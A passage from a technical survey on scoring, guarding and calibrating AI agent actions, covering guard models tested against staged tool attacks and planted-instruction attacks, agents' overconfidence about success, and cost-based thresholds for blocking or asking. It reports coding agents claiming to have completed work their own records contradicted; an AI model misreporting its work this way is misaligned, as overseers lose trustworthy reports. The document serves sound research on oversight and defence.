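where the sum covers the valid action and all its negatives, and τ controls how strongly the closest competitors count. A smaller term penalizes the model unless the valid action beats the average negative by at least 2 points. For comparison, Banerjee trained the same model on the same data in the ordinary way, to classify each action as valid or invalid on its own.

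The hardest negatives differ from a valid action by one word and have the opposite physical effect, such as "cool the water" instead of "heat the water". Banerjee kept these for the test. CWM ranked the valid action first in 93.2% of 74 such cases, compared with 86.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of five cases. The untrained model scored 48.6%, below the 59.5% for random scoring. Both trained models reached 97.8% on actions that the simulator had rejected, so CWM did better only when the wrong action closely resembled the right one. However, the labels don't isolate feasibility. Cooling water is usually possible, but it counts as a negative because it is wrong for the task.

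A second test resembled using CWM as a filter. At each step, the model ranked every action the simulator would accept, and Banerjee checked whether the action from an expert's solution was in the top K.

| Expert's action is in the | CWM, familiar tasks | CWM, new tasks | Ordinary fine-tuning, new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| top 1 | 14.5% | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| top 5 | 33.5% | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| top 10 | 60.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% |
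| top 20 | 76.1% | 58.2% | 57.3% |

On new tasks, a filter that kept ten actions would discard the expert's choice about half the time with either model. Some of the remaining actions might also lead to the goal, and a pure feasibility scorer isn't designed to rank one possible action above another. Still, these figures suggest that aggressive pruning could hurt performance.

Banerjee's case for CWM on new tasks rests on a different measure, the "safety margin". This is the score of the expert's action minus the highest score among the other valid actions, averaged over all steps. It was −2.39 for CWM and −3.96 for ordinary fine-tuning. Both are negative, so with either method the highest-scoring alternative beat the expert's action on average.

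Despite its name, the safety margin measures how a model ranks actions, not whether they are harmful. Nobody labeled any action in the test as dangerous, and the simulator allowed all the competing actions. A model could have an excellent margin even if it ranked a destructive action first whenever the expert's solution included it. The comparison may also partly reflect scale, since the ordinary model's scores were more spread out. In the earlier test, its average gap between valid actions and negatives was 17.35 points, compared with 13.10 for CWM. Banerjee left tests in a complete agent for future work, so the effect of the better margin on task completion or accidents is unknown.

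### Labeled risky tool calls

A guard model is a language model trained to recognize dangerous requests or actions. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TS-Guard, which checks each tool call before it runs. Its input is the user's request, the session history, the proposed call and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is malicious and whether the call results from an attack by a third party. Finally, it rates the call's harm as 0 (safe), 0.5 (doubtful) or 1 (clearly unsafe).

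TS-Guard is a version of the general model Qwen2.5-7B, trained further by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 responses to each example. Each response earned 1 point, minus a third of a point for each wrong answer it contained, and training made the higher-scoring responses more likely. The training set had 2,193 steps, of which 644 were clearly unsafe and 706 doubtful.

These labels are categories of apparent danger, not records of accidents. One group of examples came from ASB, a collection of staged attacks, and was labeled according to the tool the agent called: 1 for an aggressive attack tool, 0.5 for a milder one and 0 for a normal one. In the other group, three language models voted on whether a step in a malicious task was doubtful or clearly unsafe, and human checkers agreed with 90.38% of the labels. A label of 0.5 therefore does not mean a 50% chance of harm.

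TS-Guard did best on data like its training set. When doubtful steps counted as unsafe, it caught 93.85% of the unsafe steps in parts of ASB not used in its training. About half of the attack tools in ASB have openly malicious names or descriptions, so a model can catch many attacks by spotting suspicious tools. AgentDojo, a test of attacks through planted instructions, is harder in this respect because the attacker misuses ordinary tools, for instance to send an email. TS-Guard caught 89.49% of the unsafe steps there when a rating of 0.5 (doubtful) counted as unsafe, but 52.84% when only a rating of 1 did, because it rated many of them as doubtful.

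### A written policy in place of training

A general language model can do the same job by following a policy in its input that describes the dangers to look for. This requires no training labels or loss function, but developers still need labeled cases to measure how well the model works. Several coding agents use models of this type as permission checkers.

Mou and colleagues gave TS-Guard's instructions to other models, including the base model TS-Guard was trained from. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, with error rates calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall.

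| | Miss rate, 0.5 blocked | False-block rate, 0.5 blocked | Miss rate, 0.5 allowed | False-block rate, 0.5 allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TS-Guard | 11% | 7% | 47% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 1% | 78% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0% | 62% | 1% | 21% |

Training greatly reduced the base model's false alarms. The researchers observe that a planted instruction anywhere in the history led many models to flag harmless calls as unsafe. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, missed almost no unsafe steps on AgentDojo at either setting, so an operator who cares mainly about misses might prefer it to the specialist model. On ASB, however, it caught only 60% of unsafe steps.

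Prompted models can also score progress. Using a set of agent steps with human labels, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that such models have trouble distinguishing harmless exploration from errors. They may still handle new settings better than trained scorers. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes a method in which a language model first turns each observation into a list of objects and their attributes. Across five types of task, the method's error was 60% lower than a trained scorer's and 8% lower than an ordinary prompted judge's, so the ordinary judge's error was also less than half the trained scorer's.

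Which actions a score is compared with matters as much as what the scorer is asked. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, asked a general model whether each step of a finished run had made progress, and used the answers to train the agent. In WebShop, the untrained agent mostly bought the wrong products, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. Rewarding high scores would have taught the agent to browse rather than buy. They avoided this by comparing purchases only with other purchases. Their scorer sees how the run ended, so it could not serve as a gate that checks actions before they are taken.

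### Why harm labels are scarce

Most actions a working agent takes are harmless. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use, the reviewer refused 7 of 10,000 actions. At that rate, it would take about 920,000 actions to collect 644 refusals, the number of clearly unsafe steps in TS-Guard's training set. A refusal is also only a judgment, and blocking the action prevents anyone from observing what it would have done. Researchers also can't repeatedly delete a company's live database to measure how often the backup works.

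A clean record is weak evidence against rare harms. If a command does damage once in 1,000 uses on average, there is still a 37% chance that 1,000 uses will cause none. A scorer trained on a record of those uses would have no example of the damage.

Developers can produce synthetic examples, such as staged attacks and invented requests, in whatever quantity they need. These examples can cover known dangers that seldom appear in logs and include pairs of actions that differ in a single detail. But they misrepresent how common harm is. Clearly unsafe steps make up 29% of TS-Guard's training set. Suppose a scorer is perfectly calibrated on data with that share of unsafe actions and gives an action a 50% risk. If only 1 in 1,000 real actions is unsafe, and safe and unsafe actions otherwise look the same as in training, the true risk is about 0.24%. Developers can correct for this if they know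 the real rate, but they need real data to estimate it.

Adding more synthetic data also cannot cover dangers that its creators never thought of, and the data repeats any mistakes of the model that wrote or labeled it. Safiron, a guard model trained on synthetic data, caught 56% of the unsafe steps in AgentDojo and 33% in ASB when Mou and colleagues tested it. Its developers designed it to check plans, so checking single tool calls was partly outside its purpose.

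### The five methods compared

| Source of the signal | What the score estimates | Labels needed | Behavior on unfamiliar actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and planner data | Feasibility and progress toward the goal | Solved tasks | Helped in new BabyAI layouts but overruled correct plans for new block layouts |
| Outcomes of whole tasks | Value | Final rewards from many runs | Smaller gains for other agents; some scorers lose accuracy on new data |
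| Contrasts between valid and invalid actions | Feasibility, mixed with fit to the task | Valid actions and recorded failures | Expert's action stayed in the top ten about half the time |
| Labeled risky tool calls | Risk, in three categories | Steps marked safe, doubtful or unsafe | Missed 11% or 47% of unsafe steps on AgentDojo, depending on the threshold |
| Written policy | Whatever the policy describes | None for training, some for testing | Varies by model and test; GPT-4o missed almost nothing on AgentDojo but blocked many safe steps |

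## When an agent says it will probably succeed, how often is it right?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, coding agents succeeded much less often than they predicted. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on the same 100 programming tasks. The models solved 22% to 35% of the tasks, but when they reviewed the finished work, they estimated on average a 61% to 77% chance that it was correct. Robots' confidence scores came closer to actual success rates, though only in simulation and mostly on tasks that the robots usually completed.

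### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose an agent forecasts its chance of success before each of ten tasks. These numbers are invented.

| Stated chance | Tasks | Successes | Observed rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated chance on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Both points here lie below the diagonal, so the agent is overconfident.

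The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its share of the forecasts:

0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.25.

If the forecasts take many different values, an evaluator first has to sort them into bins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the choice of bins affects the result and can change which method looks best.

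The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

(3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.305.

Lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so this agent did worse than that.

Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures, which neither number measures directly. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten tasks form 25 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in 9 pairs and the same forecast in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

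A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. The table compares the agent with two other forecasters on the same ten tasks.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 50% for every task | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 95% for each success, 85% for each failure | 0.45 | 0.363 | 1.00 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between tasks. The forecasts in the last row separate every success from every failure, but all ten tasks would pass an 80% threshold.

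The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The agent's score is 0.065 for miscalibration, minus 0.010 for discrimination, plus 0.250 for the mix of successes and failures. Adjusting the stated probabilities without changing their order can remove the miscalibration term, which would lower the score to 0.24, but it can't improve the ranking.

The same split between ranking and calibration appears in practice. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, trained a model to predict whether a simulated robot's next movements would cause a collision. Removing the part of the training that rewarded calibration barely changed the AUROC, from 0.88 to 0.87, but raised the ECE from 0.04 to 0.14. The model's prediction is a risk score. Most other measurements of agents' confidence concern success, so they show little about how well an agent can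 estimate the probability of harm.

### What coding agents predicted

Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems that typically require changes to several files. Automated tests decide whether a solution works. At several points in each task, the researchers asked the same model that did the work to estimate the chance of success. The first estimate used only the task description and the existing code. Later ones used the record of the work so far, and the last used the finished change to the code, called a patch.

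| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, judging whether the patch is correct | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, looking for bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

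The estimates also distinguished successful tasks from failed ones poorly. Those made before or after the work had AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.64. All of these sets of estimates had Brier scores above 0.25, so predicting 50% for every task would have scored better. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

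The agents' estimates of success usually fell during the work, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was below its actual success rate.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a different pattern in estimates made during a task. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related collection, and after every tool call asked the working agent how likely it was to succeed. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The instructions may explain part of the difference from the results of Kaddour and colleagues, who told their estimators to look for signs of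 confusion.

More capable models did not reliably make better forecasts. On the SWE-bench tasks, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, forecast no better than the others. On 1,140 shorter Python tasks, successive Claude models became less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept predicting success at nearly the same rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts and made money, mainly because it became more cautious rather than better at spotting the tasks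 it could do. Every model's choices were roughly rational given its own estimates, so the losses came from inaccurate estimates.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be less overconfident simply because they succeed more often. A model that solved 70% of the tasks and still gave estimates averaging 73% would look well calibrated on average, even if its estimates were no higher for the tasks it solved than for the ones it failed.

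Later work still finds problems with agents' assessments of their own success. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that their stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, reports that both the builders and the agents they delivered claimed to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise. It gives no calibration figures, but suggests that an agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence of success.

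### Does a fresh reviewer do better?

After the work was done, a new session of the same model reviewed the task and the patch and estimated the chance of success. This reviewer ranked tasks slightly worse than the estimator that had never seen a solution, with an AUROC of 0.58 versus 0.62 for GPT, 0.55 versus 0.64 for Claude, and 0.51 versus 0.53 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the patch helped.

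Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The first estimator gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an external setting. The reviewer saw tidy code and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate worked better. For a one-line fix to a library catalogue, which also failed, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer estimated 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. Across all tasks, the instruction reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but it more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

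GPT's estimates improved only because they fell overall, by 11 points for correct patches and 12 for incorrect ones. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for correct patches and 16 for incorrect ones, which suggests that the reviewer was finding real faults, although the difference was not statistically significant.

A reviewer model from another company was not clearly better. On GPT's patches, replacing the GPT reviewer with Gemini raised the ECE from 0.38 to 0.56. On Gemini's patches, replacing the Gemini reviewer with GPT lowered the ECE from 0.56 to 0.44, but the AUROC fell from 0.57 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. These comparisons used only 25 tasks.

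None of this evidence directly compares a fresh reviewer with the working agent's final judgment on the same tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked agents to reflect on their submitted work and give a final estimate of success. For four of the ten models, that estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first one had.

### What robots' confidence scores are worth

Vision-language-action models don't usually state a probability of success. Many of them choose each movement from a fixed set of options and give every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and used the result as a confidence score for the whole task. They tested four models in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves household objects, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. The table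 shows some of the results for the confidence score before the first movement. The last column gives the Brier score for always forecasting the actual success rate.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MolmoAct, different objects | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, different objects | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
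| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| UniVLA, different positions | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, different objects | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |

Some of these calibration errors are much smaller than the coding agents', but the constant forecast did better in all 22 model-task combinations that Zollo and Zemel tested. The comparison favors the constant forecast a little, because it uses the exact success rate, which nobody knows in advance. Still, it shows that an agent can have a low ECE largely because it usually succeeds, even if it has little ability to tell which attempts will fail.

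Robots can also be underconfident. UniVLA failed in only 2.8% of the trials in the table, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of its ECE of 0.162. The rest must come from scores that were too low. A gate that relied on those scores would stop many attempts that were going to succeed.

In further tests with OpenVLA and UniVLA, calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then leveled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel attribute the late decline to the score measuring certainty about the next movement. After a robot knocks over a bottle, it may be very certain about that movement even though it can no longer complete the task.

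They also sketched how a robot could use the score to detect failures. The robot would stop if it was close to an object and its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, this rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, it would have interrupted a grasp that succeeded. These examples illustrate the rule but don't measure how often it would detect failures. Other researchers have built dedicated failure detectors, such as SAFE, which uses a model's internal representations instead of its movement probabilities.

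All four models had been trained on LIBERO tasks, and none was tested on a physical robot. The results therefore don't cover worn hardware, faulty sensors or unfamiliar rooms, all of which could make the scores less reliable.

### How small errors grow over a long task

A small error in an agent's estimate of its success rate on each step can produce a large error in its estimate for the whole task. For example, the agent might believe that each step succeeds 98% of the time when the true rate is 95%.

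| Steps | True chance that all succeed | Agent's belief | Gap in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 13 |
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 22 |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 31 |

The 20-step row comes from 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that every step must succeed, and that the agent cannot repair a failure. Agents that retry a failed command can do better.

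Lin and colleagues show with a coin toss how much independence matters. Suppose a task has two steps and both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance, and so does the whole task. If the first step instead needs heads and the second needs tails, each still has a 50% chance, but the task always fails. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25% in both cases. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the correct formula is

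P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. For 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the chance of completing the task could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 0% if every run contains exactly one failure.

An early mistake often leads to later ones, so failures cluster in the same runs, and multiplying the success probabilities of the individual steps underestimates the chance of completing the task. Multiplication is exact if each probability assumes that all earlier steps succeeded. A scorer's forecast for the whole task may therefore not be calibrated even if its scores for single steps are, and evaluators have to check the two separately. Lin and colleagues also found that combining forecasts from all stages of a task could hide overconfidence that appeared only late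 in long runs.

Risks add up in the same way. If a gate approves 100 independent actions that each have a 0.5% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does harm is about 39%.

### Ways to repair the estimates

The simplest repairs use past forecasts with known outcomes to learn a correction. SayCan's designers rescaled their pickup scores by hand, whereas these methods fit the scale to data. Temperature scaling uses one number, T:

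corrected p = σ( log[p / (1 − p)] / T ),

where σ turns the result back into a probability. With T = 2, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 10% becomes 25%. The order of the forecasts stays the same. On one set of 1,000 simulated robot predictions, Zhong and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE from 0.072 to 0.052.

This form of temperature scaling can only move a forecast toward or away from 50%. It could not repair GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of 73%, because the true rate of 35% is on the other side of 50%. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, can also shift all the forecasts up or down:

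corrected p = σ(a × score + b),

with a and b fitted to past outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that bug-hunting achieved. But the ranking was as weak as before, with an AUROC of 0.58. Forecasts like these can be calibrated only if most of them are close to 35%, so they would give an operator little help in deciding which patches to check.

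For robots, Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate correction to the scores for each type of movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper. Before correction, the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between types. Separate corrections gave a lower calibration error than a single correction for all types, by almost 20% in some cases.

Ensembles combine several estimates and need no outcome data. Zollo and Zemel reworded each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the confidence scores. For OpenVLA, this reduced the ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on one set of tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on another. It made little difference for the other three models. Averaging removes the effect of a particular wording but not an error that all the estimates share. Kaddour and colleagues saw this limit when they combined estimates made before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two still left GPT's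 ECE at 0.32 and Gemini's at 0.65. Taking the higher one gave GPT its best AUROC (0.68) but also its worst ECE (0.44).

Another approach uses evidence from the whole run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features of the probabilities that a model gave to its own words, including how they changed between steps and how unstable they were within a step. A logistic regression turned these features into a probability of success. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this method had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.45 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.14 for the best method that used temperature scaling. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence. Unlike the simpler corrections, this method adds information, so it can improve the ranking. Because it scores a finished run, it can help a user decide whether to accept an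 answer, but it comes too late to stop a harmful action.

Developers can also train the agent itself to forecast better. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small Qwen model state its probability of success, c, after each action in a text-based household simulator. Training rewarded it with 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward is highest on average when the forecast equals the true chance of success. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% earns 0.79 on average and a forecast of 90% earns 0.43. The training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success.

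Most of the gain came from recognizing difficult tasks at the start. The trained agent was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its forecasts could therefore help decide which tasks to give to a person, but are less suited to detecting when an attempt is going wrong. In the same simulator, a version of the agent trained on recorded runs reached an AUROC of 0.68, lower than the 0.79 reached by a forecast based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output.

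### When the tasks or the agent change

Temperature scaling and logistic recalibration, like risk scorers trained on synthetic examples, depend on how common each outcome was in the data used to fit them. If a correction brings an agent's forecasts down to around 35% and the agent then moves to a harder project where it succeeds 10% of the time, the forecasts will be about 25 points too high. Zollo and Zemel tested their corrections only on tasks like those used for fitting. An ensemble has no fitted correction that can become outdated, but it also lacks information about the new success rate.

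Zhang and colleagues measured the effect for trajectory features. They trained the method on one set of questions, applied it unchanged to another, and compared it with a version trained on the second set.

| Trained on → used on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on the target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA (both factual questions) | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
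| SimpleQA → GPQA (science) | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) → HLE (expert questions) | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven sets → GAIA (tasks with tools) | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

The method transferred well between similar types of question. A scorer trained on MMLU-Pro ranked as well on HLE as one trained on HLE itself, but its probabilities were off by about 50 points on average. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed this error. Training on seven varied sets gave better calibration on GAIA than training on GAIA itself, but somewhat worse ranking. Variety in the training data seems to help, at least for tasks that end in a checkable answer.

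Changing the agent can have a similar effect even if the tasks stay the same. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined a separate program that watches a coding agent and predicts whether it will succeed. Using 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on the same 500 tasks, Cao trained the program on runs from some models and applied it to runs from others. Calibration errors usually differed little between the new models, but two large errors persisted. The program overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11. A second set of tasks did not confirm either error, and on those tasks the program was never confident enough in a prediction of success to make a decision. The errors may therefore be specific to certain combinations of model and tasks, so an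 operator who replaces the model would need to compare forecasts with outcomes again to find them.

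## Who should set the threshold, and when should the agent ask?

Two companies can agree that a change to a program has a 20% chance of failing and still make different decisions about it, because a failure would do far more harm to one of them. The threshold depends on these consequences, not on the evidence used to estimate the probability. The user or organization that would bear the consequences should therefore set the threshold, either directly or by stating how bad each kind of mistake would be. When approving and blocking an action are both too risky, the agent should ask.

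### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an action is bad, C_FA the cost of accepting a bad action (a false accept), and C_FR the cost of rejecting a good one (a false reject). Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, accepting costs p × C_FA and rejecting costs (1 − p) × C_FR. The gate should reject when accepting costs at least as much:

p × C_FA ≥ (1 − p) × C_FR,

which is the same as

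p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR).

The right-hand side is the threshold. The table applies the rule to an action that has a 20% chance of being bad and sets the loss from a false reject to 1.

| Cost of a false accept | Threshold | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of rejecting | Decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 | accept |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2 | 0.8 | reject |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 0.8 | reject |

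If the stakes change, the threshold changes but the 20% probability stays the same. New evidence, such as a failed test, changes only the probability.

A single threshold for all actions is right only if all mistakes are equally harmful, so the threshold should be much higher for overwriting a scratch file than for deleting rows from a live database. Very low thresholds also require an accurate scorer. An error of one percentage point rarely matters at a threshold of 50%, but it is ten times the 0.1% threshold in the last row.

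### Should the scorer know the costs?

A developer could tell the scorer how serious each mistake would be and let it make the decision. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information distorts the scorer's probability estimate. The researchers collected 360 problems from Python projects, each with one patch that had passed the project's tests and one that had failed. Four AI reviewers judged these 720 patches without running them, and a fifth model, the monitor, supplied a warning or an all-clear for each patch. The study produced 15,792 responses.

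In the main comparison, each reviewer saw the same patch and evidence twice, and each time reported a probability of failure and a decision. In one prompt, both mistakes were equally serious and the threshold was 50%; in the other, a false accept was ten times as serious as a false reject and the threshold was about 9.1%. The probability should have stayed the same, but it moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer.

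Much of that movement was ordinary variation between a model's answers to identical prompts. The researchers measured this variation on a smaller set of 40 cases per reviewer. The table shows the average movement in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference.

| Reviewer | Costs changed | Nothing changed | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
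| Grok 4.3 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

For DeepSeek, the effect of the costs did not clearly exceed the variation between calls. The direction of the changes is more worrying than their size, because in a larger comparison DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT lowered their risk estimates by an average of 7 to 10 points when false accepts became more costly. Grok's average barely changed. When the monitor had given the all-clear, Mistral reported exactly the printed 9.1% threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, and never did so in the matching cases with equal costs. It may have copied the number, or decided first and then chosen a probability to fit.

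The reviewers' decisions were also poor. Each problem has one good patch and one bad one, so under the 10:1 penalty, rejecting everything gives a penalty of 1 per problem and accepting everything gives a penalty of 10. The next table compares the reviewers' own decisions with those made by applying the 9.1% threshold in code to the probabilities from each prompt.

| Reviewer | Own decisions, 10:1 prompt | Code, probabilities from 10:1 prompt | Code, probabilities from equal-cost prompt |
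|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than a program that rejects every patch. Applying the threshold in code helped only a little, so the main problem was the probabilities rather than the arithmetic. Probabilities from the equal-cost prompt brought the loss close to 1, but only because almost all of them were above 9.1%, so the code accepted at most 2.25% of the patches.

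Kudum and colleagues built a version that separates the steps. The reviewer estimates the risk without seeing any costs, code calibrates the estimate and combines it with the monitor's score, and the cost rule determines the decision. At equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches, with losses of 0.69 to 0.85. These losses were on average 0.07 lower than with the reviewer's calibrated score alone. The gain came from adding the monitor's score, not from hiding the costs. When reviewers saw equal costs and made their own decisions, their losses were 0.71 to 0.97, and only DeepSeek's was clearly worse than in the separated system. At the 10:1 penalty, the separated system accepted no patches.

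These results point to two weaknesses. The first is in the interface. A number that changes with the penalty cannot serve as an estimate of risk, and keeping the penalty out of the prompt fixes that. The second is the scorer's limited ability, which remains after the fix. GPT-5.5, the best reviewer, ranked the two patches correctly in only 73.5% of the problems, counting ties as half.

The 10:1 test was also unusually demanding because half of the patches were bad. Lowering the risk from 50% to 9.1% requires evidence that is ten times as likely for a good patch as for a bad one. If only 10% of patches were bad, a ratio of about 1.1 would be enough. The complete lack of approvals therefore doesn't reliably predict what would happen in an ordinary project. The finding that showing the costs increased losses depends less on the share of bad patches. However, the researchers always changed the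 penalty and the printed threshold together, so they cannot tell which one distorted the estimates.

Code was also better than the reviewers at using outside evidence. Suppose a reviewer gives a patch a 20% risk, or odds of 1 to 4, and a monitor that is right 80% of the time issues a warning. The warning multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the new risk is 50%. The researchers gave reviewers warnings of known reliability and compared their revised estimates with this calculation. The calculation was more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of reviewer and reliability.

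### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a person adds a third choice. Suppose the person always gives the right answer and each question costs k in time and attention. Asking is the cheapest choice when k is less than both p × C_FA and (1 − p) × C_FR, or

k / C_FA < p < 1 − k / C_FR.

If both mistakes have a loss of 1 and a question has a loss of 0.2, the agent should ask when the risk is between 20% and 80%. If a false accept has a loss of 10 instead, it should ask between 2% and 80%. In the 10:1 patch test, a gate with this rule would have sent every patch with an estimated risk below 80% to a person instead of rejecting them all. At the same 10:1 ratio, the agent should never ask if a question has a loss of more than about 0.91.

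The same reasoning applies to questions about what the user wants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent ask when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the burden on the user. A fixed confidence threshold ignores the stakes, so the agent may ask about a trivial choice but not about an important one. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in tests that included flight booking and medical diagnosis.

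A later test was less favorable. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. They penalized each question by 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was avoidable, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. The table shows average results on scales from 0 to 100.

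| Method | Task reward | Cost to the user's attention |
|---|---:|---:|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Adapted value-of-information rule | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Same limit, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 |

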